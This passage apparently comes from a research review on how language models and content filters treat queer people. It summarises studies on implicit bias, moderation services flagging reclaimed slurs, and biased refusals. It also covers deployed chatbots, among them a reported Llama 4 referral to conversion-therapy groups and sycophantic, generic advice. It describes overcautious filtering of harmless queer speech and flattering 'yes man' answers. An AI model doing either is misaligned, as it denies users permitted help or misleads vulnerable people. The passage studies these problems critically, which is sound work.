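Suppressing open prejudice has value even if the associations remain. A sixteen-year-old who asks a chatbot whether being nonbinary is an illness will read its direct answer, and users rarely ask for the kind of task that reveals associations, such as sorting adjectives between "transgender" and "cisgender". People who hold prejudices can still treat others decently, and a chatbot that reliably did so would be better than one that didn't.

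Artificial tests may also predict little about ordinary use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product, and writing exercises for people learning English. Among seven tuned models, the least biased model on the short tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks only as often as would be expected by chance. Results on one realistic task also mostly failed to predict results on the others.

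The study covered only men and women, and seven models is a small sample for measuring a correlation. If short tests don't predict bias in stories, then a model's good behaviour on explicit questions doesn't show that its stories are unbiased.

Bai and colleagues found a stronger link. In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But they put both tasks in the same prompt, so the model made each decision after listing its own associations and may have stayed consistent with them. They also designed the decisions to mirror the word test, which they acknowledge may limit how well the result applies to real situations.

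A model's associations can also have less influence on its answers when it reasons first. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the test by Bai and colleagues to four model families with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude and from 0.41 to 0.13 in OpenAI's models, though the OpenAI comparison used two different models. The score hardly changed in Gemini or Llama. Reasoning had its largest effect on stereotypes about race and guilt and its smallest on words for skin tone, such as "dark" and "light", which have many uses unrelated to people. This fits the idea that models suppress a stereotype when the text makes it easy to recognise. The test didn't include sexual orientation or transgender people.

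The strongest reason for concern about transgender people comes from a task closer to real use. Hirsch and colleagues had models act as appointment schedulers and choose between a transgender and a cisgender patient for a single slot. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for mental health care and for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care, which many transgender men also need. When asked to explain such choices, Llama 3 70B justified excluding a transgender patient from a transvaginal ultrasound on the mistaken assumption that gender-affirming care had made it unnecessary.

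When the researchers added symptoms of equal urgency to both patients' records, these preferences weakened but did not disappear. The patients were fictitious, and a real clinic could avoid most of the problem by giving the slot to whoever had waited longest. But a clinic that checked its scheduler only by asking whether transgender and cisgender patients deserve equal treatment would have missed these preferences, because every model's answer was yes.

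## How refusals and content filters treat queer speech

A chatbot can fail a queer user without writing anything biased. Suppose a queer sixteen-year-old wants help with a poem that reclaims a slur used by classmates. The chat model may refuse because it learned during tuning to decline similar requests. Or it may help, but a separate classifier may block the answer before the user sees it. Both failures can happen because the word appeared mostly in abusive text during training.

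### How a word comes to count as abuse

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which classifiers wrongly flagged sentences such as "I'm gay", and attributes these errors to the frequent use of identity words in hostile text online. In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 comments, 1,000 are abusive, and the word "gay" appears in 60 of the abusive comments and 40 of the harmless ones. Comments containing the word are abusive 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for comments in general. In a long comment, other words can outweigh this signal, but "I'm gay" has almost no other words to do so.

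Refusal training can teach a model to treat words for queer people as a reason to refuse. If nearly every training prompt that mentions lesbians is a request for abusive text, a model can do well in training by refusing any prompt that contains the word. Preference pairs with a similar pattern may explain why some reward models gave low scores to words for gay people. Developers can reduce this effect by adding harmless examples that contain the same words. This works less well for slurs, because the same sentence can be an insult from one person and a friendly joke from another.

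Developers can use such classifiers at several points. They can filter training data with one, but its mistakes leave the model with less of queer people's own writing. They can use one to score answers during tuning, which builds its mistakes into the chat model. They can also use one to check what users type and what the finished chatbot writes, and can replace this filter without retraining the chatbot. Proebsting and colleagues describe OpenAI's moderation service as a filter of this kind, applied to the output of models such as GPT-4.

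Most research on these errors tests classifiers on social media posts and comments, so it shows how filters behave but not how preference tuning affects a chat model.

### The same post from two authors

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a test around reclaimed slurs. They started with tweets by people who listed nonbinary pronouns in their profiles, and picked those that seemed to use slurs in a friendly or neutral way but that the toxicity classifier Detoxify had rated highly toxic. They turned these into 109 templates and filled each with different LGBTQ+ slurs, including "queer".

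Six gender-queer annotators, two per post, judged whether each post would be harmful if written by a member of the group that its slur names, and if written by an outsider. They labelled 15.5 per cent of posts harmful coming from a group member and 82.4 per cent harmful coming from an outsider. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which defined most kinds of harm as something an outsider does.

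The researchers then tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models. With no information about the author, GPT-3.5 caught 97 per cent of the posts that were harmful even when an insider wrote them, but only 18 per cent of the posts it flagged were harmful. If it had flagged every post, about 16 per cent would have been harmful. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly four in five of the harmless posts. Measured against the labels for outsiders, it missed 36 per cent of the harmful posts. No system could have done well on both sets of labels, because it gave each post a single score without knowing who wrote it, and the right answer depended on the author.

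Some posts do show that an insider wrote them, for instance by saying "us". On the 464 posts that both annotators thought were clearly by an insider, only 5 per cent of GPT-3.5's flags were correct. Dorn and colleagues conclude that models handle these posts worst, which is probably too harsh. The published detection rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. When harmful posts are that rare, even a fairly good classifier's flags are mostly wrong. On that estimate, GPT-3.5 flagged about 60 per cent of the harmless posts in this group, which is still most of them but a smaller share than in the full set.

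There is better evidence that the models' scores depended on particular words. The choice of slur explained at most 5 per cent of the variation in the annotators' labels, but at least 19 per cent of the variation in each language model's scores when the prompt did not specify an author.

Naming the author's group and adding four worked examples with explanations helped two of the three language models but lowered Mistral's overall score. For Llama 2, the share of flags that were correct rose from 19 to 40 per cent, which implies that the share of harmless posts it flagged fell from about 70 to about 22 per cent. The share of harmful posts it caught also fell, from 90 to 78 per cent.

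Newer models have replaced all three. The test also consists of posts that one classifier had already mislabeled, so its false-alarm rates are higher than they would be for a random sample of queer people's posts.

### Communities that disagree with themselves

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found that members of a community disagree a great deal about which uses of a slur are acceptable, which complicates the obvious remedy of asking them. Their corpus, IYKYK, has 300 posts: 100 with an anti-gay slur, 100 with the n-word and 100 with the b-word, a slur against women. At least five members of the relevant community annotated each post. The researchers recruited annotators through groups such as Queer in AI and do not claim that these annotators represent their communities.

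The table gives the annotators' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want about 0.8.

| Question | Anti-gay slur | B-word | N-word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Is it reclaimed, if the author is an insider? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Should a filter report it, if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
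| Should a filter report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other far more than the IYKYK annotators did, scoring 0.80 on a similar measure for posts by insiders. They had a detailed definition of harm to apply, whereas the IYKYK annotators had no training and answered partly from their own tastes and histories. Clear instructions can produce agreement, but whoever writes them decides much of what the community disputes.

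Some of the errors Chance and colleagues found don't depend on disputed judgments. One anti-gay slur also means a cigarette in British slang. Perspective's score for a post about smoking 20 at once was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post if an insider had written it.

### Eight newer systems and the same posts

Perspective is being retired, and many platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran the IYKYK posts through four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard) and four general models, including GPT-4o. They compared each verdict, reclaimed or derogatory, with the annotators' majority view.

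Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 also means chance. It was highest for the b-word. For the anti-gay slur it was low, above chance in some model families and below it in others. For the n-word nearly every system scored below zero, except Llama 3, which scored 0.04. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included extra definitions.

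These scores understate the systems' ability because the labels used to score them are unreliable. Each label is a majority vote among annotators, who agreed most about reclamation for the b-word, less for the anti-gay slur and no more than chance for the n-word. The systems' scores followed the same order.

Other evidence also suggests that filters are hardest on language reclaimed in Black communities. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was an insider and 0.14 if not, so the scores matched annotators' judgments much better for outsiders. For the anti-gay slur, the two differences were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30. When Chance and Chang asked models to explain their verdicts on reclaimed uses, the explanations mentioned LGBTQ people unprompted for the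 anti-gay slur, but rarely mentioned Black people for the n-word until the prompt raised the idea of an in-group. A Black queer user may have both kinds of reclaimed language misjudged in the same post.

Two of the moderation systems also failed in ways that disagreement among annotators doesn't excuse. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one, so it wasn't distinguishing between them, though its developers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot and these were free-standing posts. Llama Guard's written policy prohibits text that demeans or dehumanises people, which a reclaimed slur ordinarily doesn't do, yet it flagged reclaimed uses of the anti-gay slur and the n-word at high rates.

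Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt improved results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat. The researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed posts a system finds with how often its "reclaimed" labels are correct, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the estimated chance of a violation also fell for derogatory posts, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word the two drops were nearly the same (0.13 and 0.15), which suggests the filter had mostly become more lenient.

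Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change models' justifications more than their decisions. The models' explanations began repeating words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", whichever verdict they reached. One flaw in the experiment is that the longer prompt for the general models also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had been told this, but the shorter prompt left it out, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction. The researchers also didn't try worked examples, which had helped two of the three language models in Dorn and colleagues' study.

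### Text with no slur in it

Reclaimed slurs are a hard case. Proebsting and colleagues looked at a much wider range of text, running about 544,000 online comments and 24,000 longer texts, including film and television summaries, through five moderation services. They define speech suppression for a group $i$ as

$$\frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmless, about group } i)}{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

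A value of 2 means that a service wrongly flags harmless text about the group at twice its usual rate. For services that return scores, the researchers compared median scores instead. Perspective was the fairest of the five, but its worst result was for LGBT people. Harmless comments about them had a median score 1.58 times the overall median.

A regression separated the effect of mentioning each identity from the effects of text length, slurs and type of text. The table shows the results as odds ratios, where 1 means that mentioning the group makes no difference to the odds of a wrong flag.

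| Service | Text about LGBT people | Text about straight people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of all harmless comments. Doubling the odds of a wrong flag would raise that to 33 per cent. Claude looks fair to LGBT people in this table, but it wrongly flagged about 60 per cent of harmless comments and was more lenient when they concerned straight people. Google's service gave slightly lower scores to text about LGBT people.

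The services made far fewer mistakes on the longer texts, wrongly flagging 3 to 8 per cent of them, and neither LGBT nor straight content was consistently wrongly flagged more often. When they flagged either kind, the reason was often sexual content. Summaries from Wikipedia and film databases are tamer than most fiction, so a novelist using a chatbot might have more trouble.

Some errors could also occur because the model doesn't understand the text. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, collected 1,024 sentences containing queer slang and asked four models to define the terms. They checked 200 of the definitions by hand. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70 per cent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 64 per cent. Many of the mistakes were reasonable readings of an isolated word, such as taking "bear" to mean the animal. Given an example sentence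 and a prompt about queer slang, Claude got every definition right, while Llama got 90 per cent right and the rest partly right.

Recent models therefore recognize most of this vocabulary, and a filter that processes whole messages has the context to interpret it. But the researchers had removed vulgar, hostile and ambiguous examples, which are the ones that are hard to filter. A model can also define a term correctly and still respond badly to it. Denitto and Savoldi cite a 2025 study by Tint in which prompts with queer slang drew more negative emotional language from models than comparable heteronormative prompts.

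### Whom models refuse to insult

Refusals by the chat model itself need separate evidence. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as an essay arguing that some group doesn't deserve good jobs. They inserted the names of 41 groups in turn and sent the resulting prompts, all of which an ideal model would refuse, to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

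Llama, Gemini and GPT-4o all complied more often with requests aimed at heterosexual people than with those aimed at asexual, bisexual, gay or lesbian people, and the difference was statistically significant. The most protected of those four groups varied by model. Llama and Gemini complied least often with requests aimed at transgender men and women, and most often with those aimed at men and women in general. GPT-4o's compliance did not differ significantly by gender.

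For Gemini, the differences remained when the researchers turned off its adjustable safety filter. This suggests that they come from the model's own training, but the study tested only finished models, so it can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning.

On these prompts, models protect queer people more than they protect men. Developers may have trained their models hardest on abuse of the groups that suffer most from it, which would be a defensible priority. But a model may instead be reacting to the word "transgender", in which case it would also refuse harmless requests that contain it. The study can't distinguish these explanations because every request in it was harmful. Researchers would have to pair each request with a harmless one about the same group, such as a request for an essay on why transgender people make good colleagues. A model that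 responds to the meaning of the request should refuse only the harmful one, while a model that reacts to the word would refuse both more often than it refuses the same requests about men.

### Blocking abuse without blocking its targets

Queer people need content filters, but the filters also harm them. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured in 2024 how often five commercial services wrongly flagged harmless speech and how often they missed hate speech. The table shows results for three of the services on a dataset of ordinary online comments and on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset in which the hate is mostly implied and contains no slurs. The figures cover all target groups, not only queer people.

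| Service | Comments: harmless text flagged | Comments: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

If 20 of every 1,000 posts on a queer forum were hateful, and error rates were the same as for ordinary comments, Google's service would catch all or nearly all 20 but would also flag about 570 harmless posts. Perspective would flag 32 harmless posts and miss four hateful ones. Both would probably do worse on a real queer forum, since Hartmann and colleagues found that the services tended to flag harmless text about LGBTQIA+ people too often and to miss implied hate against them.

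If a platform raises its threshold, the score at which it blocks a post, it blocks fewer harmless posts but misses more hateful ones. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the platform needs a classifier that ranks hateful posts above harmless ones more reliably. Hartmann and colleagues measured this reliability on samples drawn half from text about one group and half from the whole of the ToxiGen dataset. Perspective ranked a hateful text above a harmless one 90 per cent of the time in the sample for women and 73 per cent in the sample for LGBTQIA+ people. Microsoft's service scored 71 and 49 per cent, and 49 per cent is no better than chance, so no threshold helps. OpenAI's service did slightly better on the LGBTQIA+ sample, with 86 per cent against 82 for women, so a gap of this kind isn't inevitable.

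According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes found that seven moderation systems were more consistent about hate speech concerning sexual orientation, race and gender than about hate speech concerning education, interests or class. This consistency does not show that the systems are accurate, because those that rely on the same words can make the same mistakes.

How strict a filter should be also depends on where it is used. On a public forum, an insult that the filter misses will hurt readers. When a teenager revises a poem containing a slur in a private chat, nobody else is reading, so blocking the slur protects nobody at that moment and denies the teenager help. The argument for a strict filter in private chats is that somebody else could use the same chatbot to write a thousand insults and post them. But a request for a thousand insults looks quite different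 from a request to fix a line of verse, and a chat model that reads the whole conversation is more likely to tell them apart than a filter that scores one message at a time.

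## What queer people experience with deployed chatbots

Filters don't block most questions about queer life, and current chatbots usually answer them politely. The remaining complaints are about what the answers emphasize and whether the advice suits the person who asked. Nearly all of this evidence comes from finished chatbots, so it shows what users encounter but not whether preference tuning causes the problems.

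### When every story is about being queer

When researchers told Google's Gemma 3 to play a cisgender man chatting about his holiday plans, it described a small gathering at his parents' place. When they told it to play a gay man, the character complained about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Neither reply is a problem by itself, but *Unequal Voices* tests whether such replies form a pattern in which queer characters talk mostly about being queer while other characters are free to talk about any topic.

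The 2026 revision of the study covers four open chat models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B. Each model acted out short scenes in five settings: housing, medical appointments, everyday conversation, recommendation letters and work. One character had a queer label such as "trans man", a non-queer label such as "straight man", or only "man", "woman" or "person". The user's opening line was often as bare as "Hi, doctor", so the model had to choose the subject. Each model wrote 18,600 replies per setting.

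Software then sorted the replies into topics, such as late rent or hormone therapy. Topic divergence measures how much the mix of topics differs between two groups of characters in the same setting:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2 \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_1 + P_2)$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two groups' shares of each topic, $M$ is their average, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence used in the RLHF penalty. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the groups have identical topic mixes and 1 if they have no topics in common. If 10 per cent of the holiday replies for straight men and 40 per cent of those for gay men concern family conflict, and the rest concern travel, the divergence is about 0.09.

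Queer characters' topics differed significantly from those of both other groups in every model and setting. With this many replies, even a small difference is statistically significant. Scores also can't be compared across models or settings, because each has its own set of topics. The topics themselves are more informative. Simulated medical conversations with queer patients were disproportionately about transition or sexual health, while other patients discussed a wider range of complaints. The study compares this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which a doctor treating an unrelated problem asks a transgender patient about their gender.

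Recommendation letters were the exception and covered similar topics for all three groups. *Unequal Voices* takes this as evidence that models can avoid the pattern. The letters' wording still differed, and the words most typical of Llama's letters about queer students included "lifestyle", "choices" and "resilience".

A word-counting classifier without access to the identity labels recognised queer replies more often than the others in 38 of 40 comparisons. For Gemma's everyday conversations, it recognised 94 per cent of queer replies, 83 per cent of those labelled straight or cisgender and 76 per cent of the unlabelled ones. The test favours the queer group because 20 of the 32 labels were queer, so the classifier had more queer examples to learn from, and because mistaking a "straight man" for a "man" counted as an error although neither label is queer.

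The researchers also tested whether people could tell the queer conversations from the non-queer ones. They took 204 everyday conversations each from Gemma and Llama, half of them queer, and removed the identity terms. Three LGBTQ+ crowdworkers rated each text on a five-point scale from "definitely non-queer" to "definitely queer", and the main analysis counted "undecided" as queer. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how many texts contained a clear clue, assuming that the crowdworkers guessed at random on the rest.

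| Model | Queer texts with a clear clue | Queer texts judged queer or undecided | Other texts judged queer or undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 69% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 87% | 29% |

The last two columns follow from the study's estimates. When the researchers counted "undecided" as non-queer instead, the shares of queer texts with a clear clue were almost the same, at 37 and 70 per cent.

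The prompt's emphasis on identity may explain part of this effect, since a model might reasonably make a character's being gay the point of the scene when the prompt includes no other detail about them. It isn't a full explanation, because labelling a character straight didn't have the same effect. Queer people do face more conflict at work and at home, so a model that never mentioned it would be misleading in another way.

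Because the study tested only chat versions, it can't show where the pattern came from. Pretraining text may mention queer people mainly in connection with discrimination, or annotators may have preferred replies that acknowledged a character's identity. Researchers could rewrite the scenes as story openings, which a base model can continue, and compare the topics before and after tuning.

### Accurate answers about trans people

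*Revealed* (Parsons, 2026) reports an investigation by QueerAF, a non-profit British publisher, into how chatbots answer questions about trans people. The researcher Chloe Turner put 168 questions to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The questions drew on a survey by Wareham, who writes QueerAF's newsletter, in which more than 180 readers said what worried them about AI. The models used at least one legal or medical term in 94 per cent of their 504 answers.

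An answer could meet this threshold by citing the Equality Act once, and many of the questions were about healthcare or policy. The 94 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how models answer questions with no legal or medical side. QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026) gives a better example, saying that asking what "non-binary" means might produce a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex. To show that models treat trans people differently from other groups, the investigators would need to ask matching questions about another group, such as gay or disabled people.

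The same article reports that the investigators rated four in five answers fully accurate, but that a third contained something acutely harmful. QueerAF still calls the results better than it had feared. Turner's main objection is that an answer can cite real reports and rulings and still give a distorted picture. For example, Claude wrote that the physical risk to cisgender women from trans women in public toilets was "statistically negligible", then presented toilet access as a highly contested debate and set out campaign groups' arguments. A reader could easily conclude that the evidence was evenly balanced.

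QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the answers with legal or medical terms drew on the Cass Review, a review of youth gender services in England, and only a handful of those mentioned that it is disputed. QueerAF calls the review widely discredited. British patients still need to know about it because it influences NHS care, so the stronger complaint is that most of those answers left out the dispute.

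The investigation is journalism by a publisher with a stake in the subject. QueerAF says it strongly suspected beforehand that the models would give largely transphobic information, and it announced the results alongside a membership drive and a stricter policy on using AI. It reported results that contradicted its suspicion, which makes them more credible. But its questions reflect its readers' worries and may be more contentious than the ones most people ask.

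Tuning could have taught the models to present both sides of any political dispute. They could also have learned this framing from British news coverage, which is closer to QueerAF's own explanation. The investigation can't distinguish between the two, and a chatbot's hidden instructions could have the same effect.

*Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar verdict on earlier models. The researchers gave two popular models real questions about trans identity from the website Quora. The answers were generally pro-trans, even when the question was highly transphobic, which is evidence that the models don't simply agree with whoever is asking. The researchers also found some highly transphobic answers and subtler forms of bias. According to Northeastern University (2026), the team used 825 questions, and the models did much worse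 when a question was at all complex, especially on medical matters.

### The Llama 4 allegation

The claim that Meta's Llama 4 recommended conversion therapy has circulated widely since 2025. Conversion therapy is the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, and major medical organisations condemn it as harmful. The claim comes from GLAAD, a US LGBTQ advocacy organisation. The earliest report appears to be Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (21 April 2025), in which GLAAD said that Llama 4 had referred to conversion therapy in answer to some queries.

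The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* quotes a Meta AI response that GLAAD posted on social media. For people looking for specific approaches, the response included the line "some individuals explore: Conversion therapy". It also listed several providers and included a warning that the treatment was controversial.

Jenni Olson of GLAAD gave a fuller account more than a year later in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*. The testers had asked for "help with unwanted same-sex attraction", a phrase used both by promoters of conversion therapy and by people struggling with their sexuality. The first answer called conversion therapy harmful and suggested good sources of support. Only the answers to the second and third prompts pointed to "ex-gay" organisations, so an auditor who asked just one question would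 have passed the model.

Later accounts repeat the allegation without adding independent evidence. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) summarises a GLAAD report that includes it. Ellerton's *GLAAD Warns AI Could Amplify LGBTQ Bias* (2026) says that the question came from the parent of a child who had just come out, which conflicts with Olson's description. QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) says that models call conversion therapy a pseudoscience but also explain why people undergo it and whom to contact. It links to GLAAD for the second part of that claim, so this may be the same evidence.

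Neither Axios' 2025 article nor The Advocate's includes a reply from Meta to the allegation. Both quote Meta's earlier launch statement that it wanted Llama to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Meta's rules for its social platforms ban content offering conversion therapy, according to GLAAD, although Meta says it needs more context to enforce the ban. Olson said in the 2026 interview that GLAAD didn't know whether the model still gave such answers.

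This finding suggests a link to tuning more than the others about deployed chatbots do. Meta announced a change in how the model should handle disputed subjects, and said that refusals on political and social topics had fallen from 7 per cent in Llama 3.3 to below 2 per cent in Llama 4. But as Axios explains, a developer can change such behaviour through pretraining data, preference tuning or hidden instructions. GLAAD tested the finished product, and neither of the 2025 articles reports how many conversations it tried. Repeating the three prompts many times on Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 would at least show whether the behaviour was new.

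### Answers about health

Errors about health can do more harm than an awkward story and may be harder for users to spot. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) cites a warning from Hafner and colleagues about models that tie the word "woman" to having a uterus. Such a model could give irrelevant advice to a transgender woman or to a cisgender woman who has had a hysterectomy.

*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that come closer to what patients might ask. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found that markers of sexual orientation reduced models' accuracy on medical questions. In interviews and tests on mental-health support by Ma and colleagues (2024), LGBTQ+ users said chatbots could miss the nuances of their identity. This fits the subtle differences Callihoo and colleagues found in answers about mental health.

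None of these results comes from clinicians rating advice that real patients received. Researchers could test this by giving a model both direct questions and clinical notes that mention the patient's identity only in passing. Clinicians who know queer patients' needs would rate the answers for safety, accuracy, privacy and usefulness. The notes would show whether a model changes its advice about a sprained ankle because the patient is gay, or too readily attributes a gay man's fever to HIV.

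Mistakes about hormones or anatomy probably come more from gaps in pretraining text than from preference tuning. Tuning may do little to correct them, though, because an annotator without medical training can't easily tell a correct answer about hormones from a confident wrong one.

### How queer people judge and use chatbots

Hobbs and colleagues surveyed 73 people online in August and September 2026, of whom 60 were LGBTQ+ and 21 were transgender. The survey covered 15 situations involving mental health, gender and sexual health, or relationships, such as coping with anxiety at work or looking for a knowledgeable doctor.

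Among the LGBTQ+ respondents, 60 per cent felt positive about using chatbots and 20 per cent felt negative. Only 33 per cent of transgender respondents felt positive, compared with 73 per cent of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83 per cent of non-LGBTQ+ respondents. Oliver Haimson, who found a similar pattern in earlier research, told The Advocate that people often can't choose whether an employer or a clinic uses AI on them.

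LGBTQ+ respondents were also an estimated 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The 95 per cent interval runs from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, and the comparison group had only 13 people.

Some respondents used chatbots because they could not afford a therapist, and others because they had nobody to ask. One was still in the closet and wanted to know how transition might affect sexual orientation. A lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area, who was considering whether to identify as nonbinary, preferred "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" to a person who might be prejudiced. Few respondents gave bias against queer people as a reason to avoid chatbots.

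This doesn't show that chatbots are unbiased. The respondent was comparing a chatbot with the neighbours, and a model with every bias that auditors have measured could still treat this person better than the neighbours would. Respondents may also miss a bias that appears only across many conversations, such as always steering trans patients towards talking about transition.

Some respondents trusted a chatbot because no person would judge them or tell anyone else. But one transgender respondent, who otherwise liked chatbots, avoided mentioning gender or sexual orientation for fear that the government might use the records to track transgender people. In a larger survey by the organisation LGBT Tech, which GLAAD cites, 73 per cent of LGBTQ adults in the US hoped that AI would help people find accurate, inclusive information, and 72 per cent worried about privacy.

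The 73 respondents were crowdworkers, and 71 per cent were under 35. They described what they had done or might do, so the survey can't show whether the advice helped. It also excluded anyone under 18, so it provides no direct evidence about minors.

### Why support can be warm but generic

Some respondents valued the chatbots' reassurance, while others called the advice generic or described the chatbot as a "yes man". Training on approval could produce both faults.

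Suppose that annotators compare two replies to the sixteen-year-old who wants to come out: a kind, general one and one with a plan, such as telling the more sympathetic parent first. The annotators don't know the family, so they imagine it. They choose the plan 73 per cent of the time if it suits the family they imagine and 12 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If the two cases are equally common, they choose the plan in 42.5 per cent of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that is equally likely to give either reply, the ideal tuned model gives the general reply about 20 times as often as the plan. Yet the teenager knows the parents and could have ignored a plan that didn't fit.

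Uncritical support has a related cause. If the teenager writes, "My parents will be fine, I'm telling them tonight," one reply might celebrate the decision, and another might ask where the teenager could stay if the parents reacted badly. An annotator may prefer the first because it is more pleasant to read, and never finds out how the parents reacted. A model trained on such judgments would learn to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy, even when raising a doubt would be more useful.

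Queer users are not the only people who benefit when chatbots agree with them. GLAAD cites research on the companion app Replika in which chatbots affirmed users' hostile views, including some about LGBTQ people. A model that always reassures a nonbinary teenager might also reassure a parent who thinks the teenager is going through a phase.

This explanation follows from how preference tuning works, but the survey doesn't test it. Replies could also be generic because companies are cautious about giving personal advice, or because the chatbot has too little information about the user. Researchers could run the SFT and preference-tuned versions of an open model on the same conversations and have queer raters count the specific suggestions and necessary warnings in each version's replies. If suggestions and warnings both became rarer after preference tuning, researchers could check whether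 the reward model gives lower scores to replies that contain them.

### When there is nobody else to ask

A chatbot's worth depends partly on what it replaces. For someone with an accepting friend or an affordable therapist, a generic reply may replace better advice. One of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents, who had been suicidal, said that AI had offered many ways to seek help. Another said they would rather have "an actual therapist in all cases" but used AI because it was free. Telling these people to avoid chatbots until the bias is gone would leave some of them with no help. Participants in Queer in AI's audit workshop made the same point about a therapy chatbot for queer youth.

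Isolation also makes the errors more dangerous. QueerAF points out that nobody else sees a private chat, so nobody can object to a misleading answer. A person who asks for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction" may have no friend who would recognise that a suggested group is an ex-gay organisation. An average accuracy score can't show whether a chatbot is safe for isolated users, because a rare referral to conversion therapy could harm one of them more than many bland answers harm everyone else. Exposure of the chat history would also do the most harm to the closeted users who benefit most from confidentiality.

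The balance of benefit and risk probably differs by task. Rehearsing what to say to a parent, learning what a word means or finding a helpline seems worthwhile even with an imperfect chatbot, because mistakes usually do little harm and the user can check the facts elsewhere. Relying on a chatbot to change a hormone dose or decide whether it is safe to come out tonight is riskier, because a confident error could harm the user's health or lose them their home, and the chatbot often lacks the facts it would need.

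Hobbs and colleagues recommend that chatbots connect users with trusted sources, professionals and people who have lived through the same thing. A standard suggestion to see a counsellor would not connect someone with help if they can't pay for it or can't let their parents find out. A sixteen-year-old in that position would need a free service that accepts minors and that they can contact without a parent's knowledge.

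## Methods proposed to make preference tuning fairer

Researchers have tried to correct these problems by changing the objective that tuning optimises, the text a model learns from, the way it responds when people disagree, or the process for choosing its principles. They have mostly tested these methods with simulated minorities or prewritten stereotypes, so there is little evidence about how any of them would change the answers queer people get.

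### Tuning for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved the impossibility result for a single reward model, proposed MaxMin-RLHF as a remedy. The method trains a separate reward model for each group of raters, then tunes one chat model for whichever group that model currently serves worst.

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
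2. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts all of that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. It measures the chat model's average score under each reward model and finds the lowest.
5. It updates the chat model to raise that lowest score, then returns to step 4.

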